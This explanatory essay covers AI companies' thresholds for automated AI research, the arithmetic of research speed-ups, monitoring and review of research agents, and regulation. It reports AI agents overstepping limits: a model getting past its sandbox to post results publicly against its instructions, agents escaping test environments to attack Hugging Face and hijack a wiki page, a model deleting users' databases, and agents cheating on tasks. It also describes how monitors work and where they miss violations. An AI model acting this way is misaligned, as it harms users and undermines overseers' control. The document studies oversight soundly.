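OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Such an engineer builds and runs experiments and fixes bugs, while the researcher decides what to test. High therefore describes a very good research intern available to every researcher at the company. The baseline stays at 2024, so tools introduced since then count towards the level even if researchers now take them for granted.

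OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of it. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would presumably have to do everything from choosing a question to reporting the answer. For the second, OpenAI would have to improve its models by a whole generation, as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of about 20), and keep this up for several months. This speed test doesn't specify any research tasks, so any mix of people and agents could meet it. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

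Anthropic once had a threshold close to the idea of a research intern. The company introduced it in March 2025 for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Junior researchers mostly work on questions that someone else has chosen, so a model would have to build, run and analyze experiments but would rarely have to decide what to study. The threshold was still stricter than OpenAI's definition of an intern, which sets no success rate, because a model that could do only half of a junior researcher's tasks would not meet it.

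Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and no longer has an entry-level threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has a single threshold for automated research, which the company can meet in two ways:

- **Substitution.** Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- **Pace.** Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without much AI help, and twice as fast as the best stretch it has seen without such help, measured over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

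The substitution test covers every research task, because the staff includes the people who choose the directions. The pace test, like OpenAI's, names none.

Anthropic intends the pace test to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. If good ideas became so scarce that progress would otherwise halve, and agents restored it to its old rate, AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it. Anthropic clarified in July that this would not meet the threshold, arguing that progress in that case might stay level.

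Google DeepMind also has separate thresholds for speeding up research and replacing researchers. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, one level applies once AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, though the framework gives no figure for "substantially". Another applies when AI can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. A team is smaller than a whole research staff, but "any team" includes teams whose job is to find new research directions.

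### Forecasters' milestones

Forecasters use milestones to predict how quickly one level of automation leads to the next. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research. Their first major milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research but doesn't have to choose the experiments. It codes far faster than the company's best engineer and costs little enough to run in large numbers.

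A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, faster and in many copies. The next stage in the scenario is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better at research than any person. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that the three systems would make progress in AI methods about 5, 25 and 250 times as fast as people working without AI. Their estimates leave out growth in computing power, so "five times" is a smaller speedup here than in OpenAI's Critical level.

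The same group released a successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It replaces the superhuman coder with an automated coder, which could take over all the coding at a leading AI project, leaving no work for human coders. The model treats research taste as a separate ability. Coding and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, while taste determines how much it gains from each:

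**research effort = number of experiments × value of an average experiment**

If automated coders triple the number of experiments while people still choose them, research effort triples. If agents also choose experiments that are twice as valuable, it rises sixfold. When a shortage of computing power limits the number of experiments, faster coding adds little, and better taste in choosing experiments becomes the main way to speed up progress.

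In this model, an AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher when it can do the coding and its taste matches that of the project's best researcher. The automated coder is an extremely capable intern, and taste is most of the difference between it and an autonomous researcher. Sherburn tried to measure taste and estimated that Claude Opus 5.5 needs less than half as much computing time as an expert, although people had chosen the problems in that test.

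The definitions compare as follows:

| Threshold or milestone | Research tasks it requires | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Building, running and debugging experiments | Help for researchers |
| OpenAI, Critical (agent) | All | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical (pace) | None named | Speed, five times the 2024 pace |
| Anthropic, 2025 entry level | A junior researcher's tasks | Substitution for staff |
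| Anthropic, current (staff) | All, including choosing directions | Substitution for staff |
| Anthropic, current (pace) | None named | Speed, twice the earlier pace |
| Google DeepMind (acceleration) | None named | Speed, with no figure |
| Google DeepMind (automation) | All the tasks of any one team | Substitution for staff |
| *AI 2027*, superhuman coder | Coding | Ability, speed and cost |
| AI Futures Model, automated coder | All coding | Substitution for staff |
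| AI Futures Model, superhuman AI researcher | All, with the taste of the best human | Ability |

### Why a tenfold speed-up may only double the pace

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined coders 30 times as fast as the best engineer, but expected them to speed up progress in methods only about fivefold. The reason is that the rest of the work doesn't speed up with the coding. If f is the share of the original working time that agents speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then:

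**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)**

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and agents do 60 hours of that work ten times as fast. Those 60 hours shrink to six and the other 40 don't change, so the project takes 46 hours, an overall speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5 times.

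| Share of work sped up | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

To work five times as fast, a company has to do 100 hours of work in 20. Agents would have to take over 80% of that work if they finished it instantly, and about 89% if they worked at ten times human speed. A company whose researchers spend 30% of their time designing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to do next can't reach that speed with coding agents alone.

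The conclusion depends on how much time those tasks take. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 spent little dedicated time on planning and most of their hours on engineering and debugging. If judgment takes only 10% of the time, agents could make the work five times as fast by speeding up only the other 90%. But people also exercise judgment while they debug or watch a run, for example when they suspect that a plausible score is wrong. That time is counted as engineering, but an agent that lacks the judgment can't safely save it.

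The formula is also too simple because it counts only working time, and much of a project is spent waiting for computers. If a ten-week project includes four weeks of training runs, making all the human work ten times as fast shortens it only to 4.6 weeks. That is again a speed-up of 2.2, even though agents have taken over every task that people did.

Parallel work can raise output without shortening any single project. While one model trains, agents can prepare five other experiments, if the company has enough chips to run them. The formula doesn't include this gain because it is based on a fixed sequence of steps.

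Agents also create new work. If people need ten hours to check the agents' output in the 100-hour example, the project takes 56 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.8. And when a task becomes easier, researchers do more of it. They may test three versions of an idea because coding all three takes less effort than working out which is best.

METR (2026) took this last effect into account in July, when it estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working. It started from an eightfold increase in code and assumed that each line was as useful as before. If coding had taken half the researchers' time, and extra code could partly replace other effort, their output would have risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The formula above gives only 1.8 for coding that becomes eight times as fast, because it assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. Every model METR considered gave a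 gain above two. All these estimates depend on the quality of the extra code, which is hard to measure.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling researchers' output doesn't double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's policy explicitly separates the two and gives an example of a doubled pace. Suppose that in a normal year the company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace would mean achieving that gain in one year.

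If computing power still only triples that year, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of progress in methods (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers must therefore improve methods three times as fast to double the overall pace.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must work to speed up the discovery of better methods. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power contribute equally to finding better methods, and computing power doesn't grow any faster, researchers must work nine times as fast to find them three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the pace of discovery and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that a company some months into such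 an acceleration needs researchers to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

A tenfold speed-up would leave 10% of the original time for everything a researcher does, including design and judgment. That is hard to reconcile with agents' weaknesses at both. Perhaps Anthropic's researchers replace careful choices with many cheap experiments, as in METR's calculation. Labor may also matter more than Cotra assumes, so that a smaller speed-up would be enough, or the staff may overestimate how much agents help them. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

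By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's Critical threshold, a fivefold pace, would require nine times the normal progress in methods and, if labor and computing power again contribute equally, researchers who work 81 times as fast. The exact number means little, because a company moving that fast would probably change how it uses its computing power. But the step from a doubled pace to a fivefold one is still much larger than it sounds.

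### Where OpenAI and Anthropic place their models

GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's indicative level for debugging and did not receive a High rating for self-improvement in September 2026, although OpenAI said that month that it had met its intern goal. The two are compatible because a system only has to be able to do certain tasks to meet the intern definition, while a High rating requires a large benefit for every researcher. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November, so by OpenAI's definitions it is at least an excellent engineering assistant, but the rating is little evidence of whether it can choose a research direction.

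Anthropic's assessments have become less certain. In February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that document, notes that the company was less confident in this view than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests were no longer informative because models scored too close to the top.

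By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the report, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

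METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

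METR also sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks.

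The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. The two figures may differ because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

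METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9. Better interns would also be expected to produce a gain on well-specified tasks. Research taste could be improving more slowly without affecting the estimate much.

Cotra did not take part in the assessment but concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the doubled pace several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

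Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, citing its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it does not consider the model itself to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It had earlier judged that Mythos 5 could not replace its engineers. Anthropic therefore based its decision on the pace test, and mostly on a forecast.

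A forecast lets a company act earlier than benchmarks do. Benchmarks measure a model only after people and agents have finished the research behind it, so a company that waits for a clear trend may act months too late. In its November 2 filing, Anthropic admitted that it had recognized a past acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast in that filing because, according to Zinner, the filing does not name the future models, predict the size of the acceleration or give a date for it.

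Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of the month so that safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own thresholds and decide when their models have crossed them. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls for independent evaluation and objects that both companies and their rivals have a large commercial interest in continuing development. Its main example is the system card for GPT-5.5. Outside groups had evaluated that model's biological and cybersecurity abilities, but none had evaluated self-improvement.

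The essay also objects that OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman research scientist". Agents already beat researchers at some narrow problems, as nine of them did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. Such agents might already qualify under a loose reading of the term, but a stricter reading would also require an agent to choose the problem and recognize whether the answer matters.

A similar dispute arose over cybersecurity in July, after an OpenAI model escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. At the time, OpenAI was treating its newest model as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that the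 upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. So the company reports findings that could restrict it, but critics still can't predict from the definition how it will classify a model.

OpenAI relies mainly on internal checks. A group of its leaders makes recommendations about safeguards, top management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The company also consults outside experts, but under its framework, OpenAI makes the decisions.

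Anthropic's policy gives outsiders a larger role. The company commits to showing outside reviewers its risk reports with almost nothing removed, and asks them to publish their disagreements. Reviewers may criticize the company freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic also accepts much of the critics' case, suggesting that third parties should probably judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. For now, it argues, AI is changing too fast for the company to specify in advance exactly which tests will decide whether it has crossed a threshold.

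Outside review has already had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that a survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence. METR expected the company to revise the public report in response.

But reviewers depend on what a company gives them. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

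The November assessment went much deeper, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question.

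Outside reviewers don't control the definitions, either. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in February, April and July of 2026, and conceded in July that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July change made the threshold harder to meet in one situation, because AI that merely prevents a slowdown no longer counts. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met without waiting for a current model to cross it, which is evidence against any suspicion that it was raising the threshold as its models approached it.

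## What each level requires of human oversight

What people should check depends on which research tasks agents have taken over, so capability thresholds don't settle it. An engineer who hands over only the running of an experiment keeps most of the chances to notice a mistake, while a company that also hands over the choice of projects loses many of them.

### What people stop seeing

An engineer who asks an agent to train the arithmetic model three times no longer watches the runs. If a run crashes and the agent fixes it, the crash and the fix may appear only in a log. But the engineer still knows what the experiment was for, can read the code, and can repeat a run whose score looks wrong.

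If the agent also designs the experiment, correct code is much less reassuring. The agent may leave out the control group that gets back random pages, and every number in its report would still be accurate. The reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, which requires someone who could have designed the experiment. The best time to review the design is before the runs start, when adding a control takes minutes rather than possibly another 16 training runs.

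Once agents also choose the research direction, each project can be sound even though nobody at the company chose the overall mix. Suppose agents use 90% of the computing budget to raise benchmark scores and 1% to test whether the new models deceive people. A reviewer who reads one project at a time won't notice that split, so people have to review the aims, the computing budget and the projects that the agents turned down.

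If an agent decides when to stop, its work loses the natural points for human review. Somebody normally looks at the results when a project ends or needs more resources, but an agent can move straight from one experiment to the next. The company then has to create review points, for example by setting spending limits or requiring approval for a run ten times larger than the agent's last.

The reviewing could be divided like this:

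| Agents take over | Who reviews what | When | Who can halt the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | The person who made the request checks code, logs and results | After each task | That person |
| Design | A second researcher checks the plan, then the conclusion | Before the runs start, and before anyone acts on the result | Either researcher |
| Choice of direction | Research and safety leaders check aims, rejected projects and computing budgets | On fixed dates | The leaders who control the budget |
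| Stopping | Staff outside the project check whether it should continue | At spending limits, and when an agent asks for more access | Staff on call, without the project's consent |

As agents take over more of a project, the power to halt it moves to people further from it, because those who depend on its success have a reason to let it continue. OpenAI wrote in September that people there still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, which are the decisions in the last two rows of the table.

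### Twenty-five hours of review a day

Even the easiest kind of review takes time. OpenAI's research organization uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If checking takes 10% as long as the agents' work, each person needs this much time for it every day:

**3.1 × 8 hours × 0.10 = 2.48 hours**

That is nearly a third of the working day, but possible. At ten times the volume, it would take about 25 hours, more than there are in a day. Some people may already have passed the limit, since the 3.1 is an average. Someone who keeps 12 agents busy for a full workday has 96 agent-hours to check, which takes almost ten hours.

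The 10% is an assumption, and it probably fits execution better than design. Deciding whether an experiment rules out a rival explanation may take an afternoon, much longer than the minute it may take to rerun a test.

If agents do ten times as much work and people still review for 2.5 hours a day, reviewers could either spend 36 seconds on each agent-hour or check one task in ten properly. Checking a sample of tasks is a good way to measure how often agents go wrong. If reviewers check 300 tasks chosen at random and find no serious fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of tasks have one.

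Sampling is much worse at catching a particular fault. If people check one task in ten, a disastrous task has a 90% chance of going unchecked. A fault rate of 1% means 100 bad tasks in 10,000. Reviewers can do better by checking more of the tasks that matter most, such as large training runs and results that will change a decision. But this works only if they can tell in advance which tasks those are, and a silent bug can occur in a routine one.

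### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every task, but it raises false alarms. Suppose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and commit a serious violation in ten of them. A reviewer that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 109 alerts. At 15 minutes each, people would need 27 hours a day to check them, and only one alert in 12 would be real. If the reviewer wrongly flags only 0.1%, it produces about 19 alerts, which take less than five hours to check.

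A second AI reviewer may help less than it seems to. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one fault in 100. But if they run on the same model, they may find the same bad argument convincing, and then the second reviewer adds almost nothing.

Someone also has to act on the reviewer's findings. In the shadow evaluations, a reviewer repeatedly rejected the agents' papers but couldn't make them start over.

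OpenAI's monitoring has changed quickly on this last point. In March 2026, the company used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read its internal coding agents' sessions and send suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The system read sessions after they had ended, so it could find a violation but not interrupt it.

The version that OpenAI described in August works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. The stages reduce false alarms, but the investigators never see a violation that the detectors miss. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output, so monitoring 25 agent-hours takes about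 as much computing power as running the agents for another five. The computing power needed grows with the amount of work, but a company can buy more chips more easily than it can find more expert reviewers.

If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In most engineering jobs, by contrast, somebody has to prove there is a problem before work stops.

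OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes the switch, a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. The system stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the models if the system itself fails.

Deciding whether to stop a model takes far longer than stopping it. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to assess it. A model could therefore keep acting for about an hour, which has been long enough for one of OpenAI's models to do something it shouldn't have.

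### A research success that broke the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described what happened when the company tested an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The test was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time.

The run went well as research. The model found a better schedule for reducing the size of training adjustments over time, and several later record entries cited the idea, including one from an agent using Claude Opus 4.7.

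OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had run into the same restrictions and given up.

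OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and other incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of steps, because the company had found that each step can look acceptable even when together they lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue.

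OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried to clear some frozen programs with a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious breach over the next several weeks.

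### Research ability and access are different risks

The speedrun took research skill, but the harm came from what the model could access. The same was true of most agent incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026.

The best-known incident happened in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Other agents took over a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (September 7, 2026).

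Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached more sites than OpenAI first disclosed. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times. In the process, they left a user's access key in a log anyone could read.

After similar incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on tasks so hard or impossible that the agents tried to cheat, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. In some separate incidents during outside security tests, the access was deliberate. OpenAI said the UK AI Security Institute had left the internet on to make its test more realistic and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

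Several developers using GPT-5.6 Sol also reported that it had deleted their files or whole databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

An agent far below researcher level, unable to choose a good research question, can still do serious harm if it has broad access. The attack on Hugging Face came four months before OpenAI rated any released model High for self-improvement, and deleting a database takes only one command and the permission to run it. A much better researcher may have little opportunity to do harm if its environment is well sealed.

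The two risks affect each other. A company gives better research agents more access because they need it for their work, and an agent that is good at finding faults in training code is probably also good at finding faults in security. Research ability also carries a slower risk. An agent that helps train the next model could build a flaw into it without leaving its sandbox, and people might not notice it for months.

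Supervision should depend on both the system's autonomy and its access. An intern with permission to change production systems needs close monitoring of its actions, even if somebody checks all its results. An autonomous researcher in a sealed environment needs less monitoring, but much more review of its aims and conclusions.

METR's catalog *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each case by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. It includes more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating, 24 incidents from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously. METR warns that the public accounts often contain too little information to grade a case well.

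### The pause of July and August 2026

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training. It then restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, while it strengthened the research environments and tested them against attack. Some other research resumed earlier under the new controls.

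OpenAI imposed the second set of restrictions because it concluded on August 6 that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

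In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they behaved as intended. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. In September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training because of its own incidents.

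OpenAI reported that the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in the week after the August restrictions. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing power in these workloads, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

The restriction therefore changed which models the researchers worked on much more than how much training they did. That may be enough if the danger comes from one model. If the concern is the overall pace of AI research, a company or government would also have to decide what happens to the chips that a restriction frees, as OpenAI itself notes.

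According to Ruiz in *Did OpenAI lose control?*, OpenAI paused training again in September after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites.

### What the research thresholds trigger

The August measures followed from OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, not its AI research threshold. The framework requires less at the first research level. According to the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating for cybersecurity requires security controls, safeguards against misuse and, probably, safeguards against the model's own misbehavior during large-scale internal use. A High rating for self-improvement mainly requires security controls, which protect the model from theft but do little to help people supervise the model's research.

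At the Critical level, the framework commits OpenAI to halting development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. As of April 2025, the company had not specified them, according to the essay.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closer to addressing supervision. When a model reaches one of its research thresholds, the company reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's former entry-level threshold required stronger security and a similar written argument about the risk that a model would pursue its own aims. Anthropic's current policy relies heavily on risk reports that outsiders review.

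OpenAI has since moved in the same direction. Its staff can't use Astra-class models internally until the models pass an alignment evaluation (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) argues that companies should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of ability brings behavior that nobody can fully predict.

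By November, OpenAI was describing its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists containment in sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misbehavior once outsiders have access. This order suits research agents because they do most of their work in the first two stages, before the public knows about them.

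### Anthropic's limits on Fable 5

Anthropic has also restricted customers' use of its models to build competing ones. When it released Claude Fable 5, it added classifiers, programs that detect requests in three sensitive areas: biology, cybersecurity, and the development of frontier AI models. If a request triggers a classifier in the chat interface, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

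Anthropic initially planned to alter a narrow set of requests about frontier AI development, or weaken the model's help with them, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of requests and 0.1% of organizations, and said the main targets were foreign adversaries.

The secrecy was meant to stop users from seeing when a classifier had triggered and rephrasing a request until it got through. A visible classifier has to block a wider range of requests to be equally effective. But a researcher whose experiment went wrong could not be sure whether the cause was a bug, a bad idea or deliberately weakened help, so many people who would never have triggered the filter had reason to worry about it. After strong criticism, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours and made every switch visible.

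A model can speed up a competitor long before it replaces anybody. Anthropic can therefore be right in judging both that Mythos 5, the version of the model without these restrictions, was not close to replacing its engineers and that the same abilities were worth keeping from rivals, even though the limits seem inconsistent with its thresholds. The restrictions apply to outsiders but not to Anthropic's own use. They protect its business as well as the public, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted.

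### What the law requires

Most AI law concerns products that reach the public, whereas research agents do much of their work inside the company that built them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is an exception. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

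New York's RAISE Act resembles the California law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, describes how to comply and covers risks that arise while a company is developing a model for release. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. A research agent that a company never sells may therefore fall outside the Act, even if it helps build models that the company does sell.

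OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* both as its published framework under the California law and as its public summary under the EU code. The document covers cybersecurity, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

These laws have two gaps that matter for automated research. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The takeover of a wiki page falls far below that threshold, and Fortune cites a critic who says the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. The California law also doesn't require companies to measure how much of their research AI does. A company could double its pace of progress without having to report it, as long as it found no catastrophic risk.

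### OpenAI's call for mandatory tracking

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that Congress close the second gap by requiring companies to evaluate and publicly report their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would develop ways to measure that progress. CAISI-certified outside assessors would periodically check the companies' figures, their most capable internal models and how the companies monitor those models.

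CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before release, but it couldn't block their release. It would recommend safeguards, and the company would decide whether to adopt them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The federal rules would also replace state laws on the same risks. Under the proposal, governments would therefore learn much more about automated research but gain no way to stop it.

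In June, OpenAI proposed mandatory reports only for incidents with deployed models. That proposal would not have covered the summer's attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were in a testing environment. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that companies should promptly notify any organization whose security their models breach during development or testing. Lehane also called for shared standards on when development should slow down or stop.

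OpenAI's latest proposal would have companies show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models reach an agreed level of ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI has not said where the threshold would be or how a company would pass. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors. If so, companies have reason to want common rules and to avoid waiting too long for them.

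### Could automated research make AI safer?

The case for continuing towards an autonomous researcher is that it could also work on safety. Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that general AI progress has produced important safety methods, such as training models on people's judgments of their answers and monitoring models' written reasoning. Pachocki also expects that people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to defend against dangerous agents, and calls this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.

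Agents have already produced useful safety research, as in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. Newer models can also behave better. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if OpenAI gives agents twice as many tasks, the number of warnings returns to about where it was.

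Kahn finds the defensive argument circular, because it proposes more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. This approach isn't necessarily a mistake, since software companies routinely use new technology to defend against new attacks, but it depends on safety work speeding up as much as other AI research.

Suppose a dangerous ability is 12 months away, and its safeguards also need 12 months of work. If agents make general AI research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, the ability arrives after four months and the safeguards after six, so automation has created a two-month gap. If safety research instead becomes four times as fast, the safeguards are ready a month before the ability arrives.

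Safety research may gain less. Agents do best when a program can score the result, but a model can score higher for good behavior by learning to behave well only in the test. People would have to judge whether the model's behavior had really improved, and review is already the scarce resource. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

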